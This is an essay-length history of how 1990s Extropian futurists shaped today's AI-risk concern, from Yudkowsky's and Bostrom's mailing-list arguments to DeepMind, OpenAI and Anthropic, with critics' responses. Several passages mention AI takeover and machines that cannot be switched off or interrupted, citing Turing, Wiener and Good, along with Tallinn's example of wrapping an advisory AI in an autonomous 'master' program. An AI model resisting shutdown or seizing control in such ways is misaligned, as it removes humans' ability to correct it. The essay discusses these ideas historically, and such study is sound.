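E/acc remains small under its own name. Wikipedia's *Effective accelerationism* still noted in 2026 that people had described it as a fringe movement. Similar hopes have reached a much larger audience through Elon Musk, who wrote in October 2026 that "propagating super intelligence to the stars" would be a great success for a "biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. Torres reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026) that many readers took Musk to mean that machines should replace people. More than five million people had seen the post within days, about ten thousand times as many as read the Extropians list in 1995.

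## How much today's concern owes to the 1990s futurists

Musk had already used the bootloader image as a warning in August 2014. After reading Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, he wrote that he hoped people were not just "the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence" (Frank, 2015, *Come With Us If You Want to Live*, *Harper's Magazine*). A year later he helped found OpenAI. Bostrom had tried out parts of the book's argument on the Extropians in the 1990s, which connects a mailing list with a few hundred readers to one of the world's leading AI companies.

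Some steps on that path are documented. For others, the only evidence is one person's recollection years later, in one case from someone who was suing the company at the time. Several of the scientists who now warn about AI reached their views in other ways.

### From the list to a research field

In the early 2000s Yudkowsky did much of his arguing on his new mailing list, SL4. He named it after a scale he had made up for how strange a future people could discuss calmly, which put the Singularity at "shock level" four. Hibbard argued with him there about smiling faces and mannequins. One former participant looked back on the list "in horror" and wrote that "Participants knew nothing", in a comment on Aaronson's *Book Review* of a 2019 book about Yudkowsky's followers.

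Yudkowsky found a wealthier audience through the Foresight Institute. Frank reports that at one of its dinners in 2005 he met Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and an early investor in Facebook, and invited him to speak at the first Singularity Summit. These public conferences ran from 2006 to 2012, according to an outline by Globaia. Drexler, Bostrom and More also spoke at the first. Thiel became one of the Singularity Institute's main donors, and in 2012 its yearly revenue passed $1 million for the first time, about ten times what Yudkowsky had thought in 1999 he would need to get his AI started.

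Yudkowsky found most of his readers through blogs. Overcoming Bias, where he and Hanson later held their debate, opened in November 2006 with sponsorship from Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute. In 2009 Yudkowsky founded LessWrong, according to TIME (2023). Its readers resembled the Extropians. Of the 1,636 who answered a 2013 survey, 88.8% were men, and the average age was 27. A quarter had discovered the site through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's very long fan fiction in which Harry studies magic scientifically. DT Next's *DoomsdAI*, a reprint of a *New York Times* profile, reports that employees of top AI companies still tell the reporter, somewhat sheepishly, that the story inspired their choice of career.

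The same survey shows how much the fears had changed since 1997. Respondents thought an engineered pandemic was the disaster most likely to kill 90% of humanity before 2100. They ranked unfriendly AI third and nanotechnology last of eight.

Bostrom took the list's questions to Oxford, where his institute opened in 2005. It employed Sandberg and later Drexler, and Oxford closed it in April 2024. The institute reached its largest audience with Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which The New Yorker noted was a *New York Times* best-seller. In a review of a book by the journalist Tom Chivers, Aaronson reports that Chivers treats *Superintelligence* as decisive in getting Bill Gates, Musk and government officials to discuss AI risk.

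Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, said that the Singularity Institute was the first group to bring AI risk to his attention. The remark appears in Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), the edited record of a phone call and some e-mails between him and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Tallinn also put the chance of dying in an AI disaster "in double digits" and compared his situation to having a terminal disease.

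Karnofsky doubted that the Institute's work would matter. He proposed a safer kind of AI that would resemble Google Maps, which shows a route but does not drive the car. A person would ask it how to reach a goal, read the instructions and decide whether to follow them. Tallinn answered that anyone could connect such a program to a trivial "master" program that kept asking for the best next action and carried it out. In his example, the master program asked which data to send over the internet to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere. Karnofsky thought that connecting a car to Google Maps in this way was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". Tallinn was right about this, because companies now sell AI agents that work in much the way he described, though for ordinary purposes.

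A third person on the call, Dario Amodei, was more sceptical than Karnofsky. Tallinn had spoken of defusing a bomb, and Amodei replied that there might be no bomb, or that it might look so different from what they imagined that their efforts would set it off. He thought the concepts of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI were so vague that they probably "just won't apply at all to what actually happens". Ten years later he co-founded Anthropic to build AI more carefully.

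Karnofsky's organisation moved slowly because it wanted to see specialists take the arguments about AI risk seriously, and did not find the arguments alone sufficient. According to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, its staff already knew the arguments but first wanted to find out why so few mainstream computer scientists had engaged with them. They returned to the subject after a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015, where academic AI researchers met people from Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's circles. The project became Open Philanthropy, which gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and grew into the largest funder of AI safety research.

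### DeepMind

Shane Legg's interest began with Kurzweil. He told TIME that he read *The Age of Spiritual Machines* while working as a software engineer and concluded that human-level AI had a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. He had also worked for Goertzel, and they popularised the term "artificial general intelligence". Legg thought of the term independently in 2002, but Mark Gubrud, whose paper on nanotechnology and war had alarmed Yudkowsky, had used it in 1997.

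Legg was arguing with Yudkowsky about strategy two years before DeepMind existed. In comments from September 2008, he predicted that a team devoted to friendliness would lose the race. If somebody was going to switch on a superintelligent machine, he preferred one that would "only probably kill us" to one that almost certainly would, so he thought the aim should be to "maximise the safety of the first powerful AGI". A second Shane commented in the same thread, but the attribution to Legg is sound because another commenter's reply gives his full name.

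Yudkowsky answered that people who wanted to build AGI had not understood even the basic problems he had already worked out, and that those problems looked like "automatic killers". Legg nevertheless called AI his "number 1 risk for this century" in a 2011 interview on LessWrong. He put the chance that it would cause extinction soon after reaching human level at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and said nobody had a good estimate. He also feared that once mainstream researchers began to worry, companies and governments might secretly panic and start an arms race.

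In 2010 Legg, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman were looking for money for DeepMind. According to Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026), as retold in one *Book Review*, Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who then introduced them both to Thiel. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) also credits Yudkowsky with the introduction. Hassabis met Thiel at a party in Thiel's San Francisco house. He had spent a year preparing for the meeting and planned to win Thiel over by talking about chess. Thiel and his firm became DeepMind's first major investors, putting in £1.4 million (about $2.25 million at the time). Tallinn's fund invested in later rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company.

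DeepMind's founders believed they were the right people to build AI because they understood its danger. When they sold the company to Google for $650 million, they required that nobody use its work for military purposes and that an independent board oversee any AGI. They had turned down a larger payout from Facebook, which would not accept these terms. Concern about AI therefore affected the sale, although the board did not meet until August 2015 and could not stop Google from competing.

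### OpenAI and Anthropic

Hassabis also introduced Musk to the danger. Over lunch at SpaceX around 2012, Musk said he wanted to settle Mars as a refuge from disasters on Earth. Hassabis replied that this would work unless superintelligent machines followed the settlers there. Musk had no answer, according to Metz and colleagues, and soon invested in DeepMind to keep an eye on it. Musk's plan was much the same escape that den Otter had proposed on the Extropians list in 1999.

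Musk quarrelled with Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, at Musk's birthday party in July 2015. Page expected many kinds of intelligence to compete for resources and the best to win. Musk said that this would doom humanity, and Page called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over digital life. Yudkowsky and Bostrom had argued over the same point in December 1998, when Yudkowsky defended the position that Page later took. Nobody has shown that Musk or Page knew of that exchange.

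Musk gave his account under oath in April 2026, while suing OpenAI for abandoning its charitable purpose. Fortune (2026) remarked that he attributed the company's whole origin to the insult. Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* quotes his testimony that Page would have been content for AI to wipe out humanity so long as the AI survived. Musk had a reason to present OpenAI as an effort to save humanity, since he was accusing his former partners of betraying that purpose. The jury sided with OpenAI, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026).

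Sam Altman, OpenAI's other main founder, gave his reasons in a February 2015 blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*. He called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was more likely to appear but less likely to kill everyone. The post recommends Bostrom's book. In 2023 Altman added that Yudkowsky had been "critical in the decision to start OpenAI" and might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize. He also wrote that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up AGI, although Yudkowsky by then wanted a worldwide halt to its development.

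OpenAI's founders inherited the 1990s futurists' fear of AI but not their remedy. They announced that they would spread AI's benefits as broadly and evenly as possible so that no single company would control it. *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), an essay on Slate Star Codex, a blog that many LessWrong readers followed, responded with a parable. A country invents an atomic bomb that anyone can build at home but that destroys half the world if the builder makes a mistake. Its leaders, afraid of a monopoly, mail the instructions to every household, and within a week everyone is dead. Yudkowsky had earlier raised much the same worry about making nanotechnology available to everyone.

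Amodei led OpenAI's work on large language models and thought the company's 2019 deal with Microsoft had made it too commercial. After he and others failed to persuade the board to remove Altman, about 15 of them left and founded Anthropic in 2021. Metz and colleagues connect Amodei with the effective altruists, and Alton's *The end is nigh* calls Yudkowsky a key influence on that movement. The Extropians therefore influenced Anthropic, but only indirectly, and the 2011 call shows that Amodei did not simply adopt Yudkowsky's ideas.

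The evidence for these connections varies in quality:

| Connection | Main evidence | Does it rest on one person's memory? |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's book gave Legg his forecast | Legg's interview with TIME | Yes, though he had published the forecast itself by 2011 |
| The Singularity Institute alerted Tallinn | Karnofsky and Tallinn | Yes, but he said so within a few years |
| Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Thiel | Metz and colleagues; Mallaby's book | No, two researched accounts agree |
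| Bostrom's book influenced Musk and Altman | Musk's tweet of 2014; Altman's post of 2015 | No, both wrote at the time |
| Page's insult led Musk to found OpenAI | Musk's testimony | Others saw the quarrel, but only Musk can vouch for the motive |
| Yudkowsky influenced the decision to start OpenAI | Altman's remark of 2023 | Yes |

### Warnings from elsewhere

People worried about intelligent machines long before the Extropians did. In 1863 the novelist Samuel Butler argued that machines were evolving faster than people and would replace them, and that people should destroy the machines while they could. Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, said in 1951 that once machines could think they would soon surpass human abilities, and that people should at some stage "expect the machines to take control". Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, came closest to the modern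 argument. In 1960 he warned that if people cannot interrupt a machine once it has started, they had better be sure that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire". He also thought that no machine could be both completely intelligent and completely obedient.

Good, who had worked with Turing on codebreaking during the war, opened his 1965 paper by saying that humanity's survival depended on building a superintelligent machine early. In 1970 he proposed that an association should study the consequences of such machines, and he already saw that switching off the power might not work. In a private note from 1998, which the film-maker James Barrat later published, he suspected that "survival" should be "extinction". Good therefore reversed his view four years before Yudkowsky did, and independently of him.

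These early writers influenced today's concern partly through the Extropians, because Vinge quoted Good and Yudkowsky read Vinge. But AI researchers could also read them directly. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, ended the first edition of his standard AI textbook in 1995 by asking what would happen if the field succeeded. *Superintelligence FAQ* quotes his later warning of "species-ending problems". Russell drew on both traditions. He often cites Wiener, and the third edition of his textbook also discusses Yudkowsky's work on Friendly AI.

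Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who developed the methods behind today's AI, are the clearest examples of people who came to this concern separately from the futurists. Legg told TIME that both had thought his forecast "pretty crazy". In 2023 they decided that human-level AI might be five to twenty years away and began to warn about it. Hinton left Google to speak freely. He had changed his mind because of the new models' performance and the thought that many copies of one digital mind can share whatever each of them learns, which brains can't do. According to the Future of Life Institute, John Hopfield, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with Hinton, signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause.

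Even this group used organisations and writing that the others had produced. The Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn co-founded, organised the pause letter. Bengio has said that reading more on the subject increased his concern, and much of the available writing was by Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Russell.

### If there had been no Extropians

The technology would almost certainly have arrived without the futurists. Neither Hinton's image-recognition program of 2012 nor the auction that followed owed anything to the mailing list. Baidu offered him and two students $12 million, and Google won at $44 million after bids from Microsoft and, briefly, DeepMind. Some of the inventors would probably still have become alarmed once models could hold a conversation and write programs, because that is roughly what happened to Hinton.

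It is harder to tell how much sooner powerful AI came because DeepMind and OpenAI existed. In an interview quoted by Fortune (2025), Altman said "It's impossible to overstate how nonmainstream AGI was in 2014" and recalled that people were afraid to talk to him about it. If AGI was that far from the mainstream, a company pursuing it might have failed to raise money in 2010 without Thiel. But another *Book review* of Mallaby's history reports that Thiel had liked DeepMind partly because it was a contrarian bet, and that by late 2012 he had stopped investing because it was too expensive and too mainstream. The reviewer finds the second reason bizarre. Thiel and Altman were probably describing different people, since investors had noticed the value of AI talent while most researchers still avoided talking about human-level machines. If so, DeepMind might have found backers two or three years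 later even if it had failed to find them in 2010.

Without the futurists, concern about AI would probably also have come later, with far fewer people ready to work on it. Bostrom's book appeared nine years before Hinton changed his mind. In those years DeepMind and OpenAI hired safety researchers, donors learned whom to fund, and the field acquired much of its vocabulary.

Whether this head start did more good than harm depends on how many people used it. Suppose 20 researchers each worked on safety for ten extra years, for a total of 200 years of work. If the same influence brought powerful AI two years closer, at a time when 1,000 people work on safety, it took away 2,000 years of work. On these numbers, Yudkowsky's efforts did harm by his own standards, as some of his readers believe. This calculation overstates the harm if most of those 1,000 people entered the field because of the early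 20, or if AGI would otherwise probably have come from a company whose founders had never thought about the danger.

The Extropians may also have delayed concern among scientists, who had good reason to avoid a subject they associated with cryonics and immortality. Aaronson, who had known Hanson and Yudkowsky for years, wrote that the movement's "cultier aspects" had repelled him.

### One ideology of hope and fear?

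Critics see more than influence in this history. The best-known version of their argument is *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), by Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who had co-led Google's ethical AI team, and the philosopher Émile Torres. The acronym stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmism here means a recent movement, which Goertzel helped shape, to spread mind through the universe. Longtermism is the view that the far future should weigh heavily in decisions now.

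Gebru and Torres argue that the movements share members, donors and meeting places, and descend from early twentieth-century eugenics. They say the movements also share a goal, a technological utopia of improved or artificial beings, and see AGI as the means to it. On this view, people who fear that AGI will kill everyone and people who want it immediately disagree only about how to reach utopia. Gebru and Torres also argue that companies inspired by this goal are trying to build a system that can do anything, which engineers can't test for safety because nobody has defined what it is for. Gebru and Torres want developers to build systems for specific tasks instead.

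Gebru and Torres are right that the movements shared members and donors, as Thiel's role shows, and their claim about a shared goal fits several of the people involved. Yudkowsky's institute set out to build the superintelligent AI it now wants to ban, and Bostrom thought it would be an existential disaster if humanity stayed merely human. The link to eugenics is weaker. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, did lead the British Eugenics Society. But the worst eugenic programmes relied on state coercion, while More wanted individuals to choose changes to their own bodies without state interference. Gebru and Torres can answer that private choices can also express contempt for disabled people, which is a fair criticism of some transhumanists but has little to do with whether an AI might be dangerous.

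Adam Becker, a science writer with a doctorate in astrophysics, makes a similar case in *More Everything Forever*. An extract, Becker (2025), opens with Thiel saying he prefers *Star Wars* to *Star Trek* because *Star Wars* is "the capitalist show". Becker thinks these futures appeal to billionaires because they turn every problem into one that more technology can solve, justify endless growth and promise an escape from death. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), the chapter on Kurzweil, notes that Kurzweil rated his own predictions 86% accurate and that some independent estimates are much lower. Becker argues that exponential trends always end, so both hopes and fears about the Singularity rest on a mistake. This argument works better against Kurzweil, who extrapolated from trends, than against Hinton, who reacted to programs that already existed.

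In his seven-part series *Extropia's Children*, reissued as *Extropia's Children Redux* (Evans, 2023), the writer Jon Evans traces rationalism, cryptocurrencies, effective altruism and today's philosophy of AI to the 1990s list. He also traces cult-like groups and neoreaction, a movement against democracy, to the list. The claim is strong for cryptocurrencies, since Finney and Szabo wrote about the main ideas behind them in *Extropy*. The list only partly explains effective altruism, because many of the movement's founders began with global poverty and the arguments of the philosopher Peter Singer.

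Academic researchers have also begun to study the field. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues examined how its members recruit and persuade one another through web forums, career advice, forecasting and prize competitions. They argue that these activities reinforce each other and give one community a lasting voice in companies, universities and government.

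Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, makes a more specific complaint about what the field inherited. He traces the choice between "friendly" and "hostile" superintelligence to Yudkowsky's work of 2001 and thinks it made a political problem look technical. To show what it leaves out, he imagines that programmers have solved the technical problem and that firms compete with almost no legal limits. The earnings that firms keep are:

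*RE* = *F* − *wL* − (*i* + *δ*)*K* − *g*

Here *F* is what firms produce, *wL* is wages, *iK* is payments to investors, *δK* is wear on equipment and *g* is taxes. Firms that keep more of their output grow faster and displace the rest. Competition therefore pushes wages down to subsistence, or to nothing if machines do all the work. It also pushes *i* toward zero, because a firm that pays its owners nothing can outgrow one that pays them, so even the rich eventually lose.

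The harm in this story comes from selection, as in Hanson's model of the race for the stars, rather than from anyone giving a machine the wrong goal. The selection happens through the market, whose "spontaneous order" More admired. Real owners would have some power to resist, since they can vote to pay themselves. The criticism still holds against a plan that only aligns an AI with its programmers, but it applies less to Yudkowsky's present demand for a treaty, because that demand is political.

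Defenders reply that the grouping joins people who disagree about the main question. In 2023, Eli Sennesh and James Hughes, the sociologist who reported the poll of Extropians, complained that the acronym worked like a conspiracy theory and left out left-wing futurists. Globaia's outline lists Kurzweil and Yudkowsky together as figures of singularitarianism, though Kurzweil expects to merge with AI and Yudkowsky expects it to kill him. Goertzel (2015) examines Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's arguments over more than thirty pages. Garfinkel, who worked at Bostrom's institute, stopped finding the central argument of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* very compelling but still regarded AI safety as a high priority.

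People in the "bundle" probably take superintelligence seriously, but they differ on whether to build it, delay it or ban it. The label is therefore more useful for tracing who met whom than for predicting what they will support.

The other reply is that an idea's origins don't show whether it is true. Aaronson praised Chivers for judging the rationalists' ideas "from true to false, rather than from quirky to offensive". Aaronson had moved closer to the group for four reasons, including progress in deep learning. One reader objected that two of the reasons were social, namely that the group's members had stood by him during an online quarrel and that he admired one of their bloggers.

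Where experts got their concern matters when people count the experts on each side. Suppose that a well-informed person is twice as likely to give a warning if the danger is real as if it isn't. Five warnings reached independently multiply the odds of danger by 2⁵, or 32. If four of the five people took their view from the fifth, the five warnings together only double the odds. Musk, Altman and Gates voiced their fears within about a year of Bostrom's book, so their warnings add little to his. Hinton's and Bengio's add more, because both men had known of the idea and dismissed it, then changed their minds after seeing what their own methods could do. But they were looking at the same few models, so their warnings aren't fully independent of each other.
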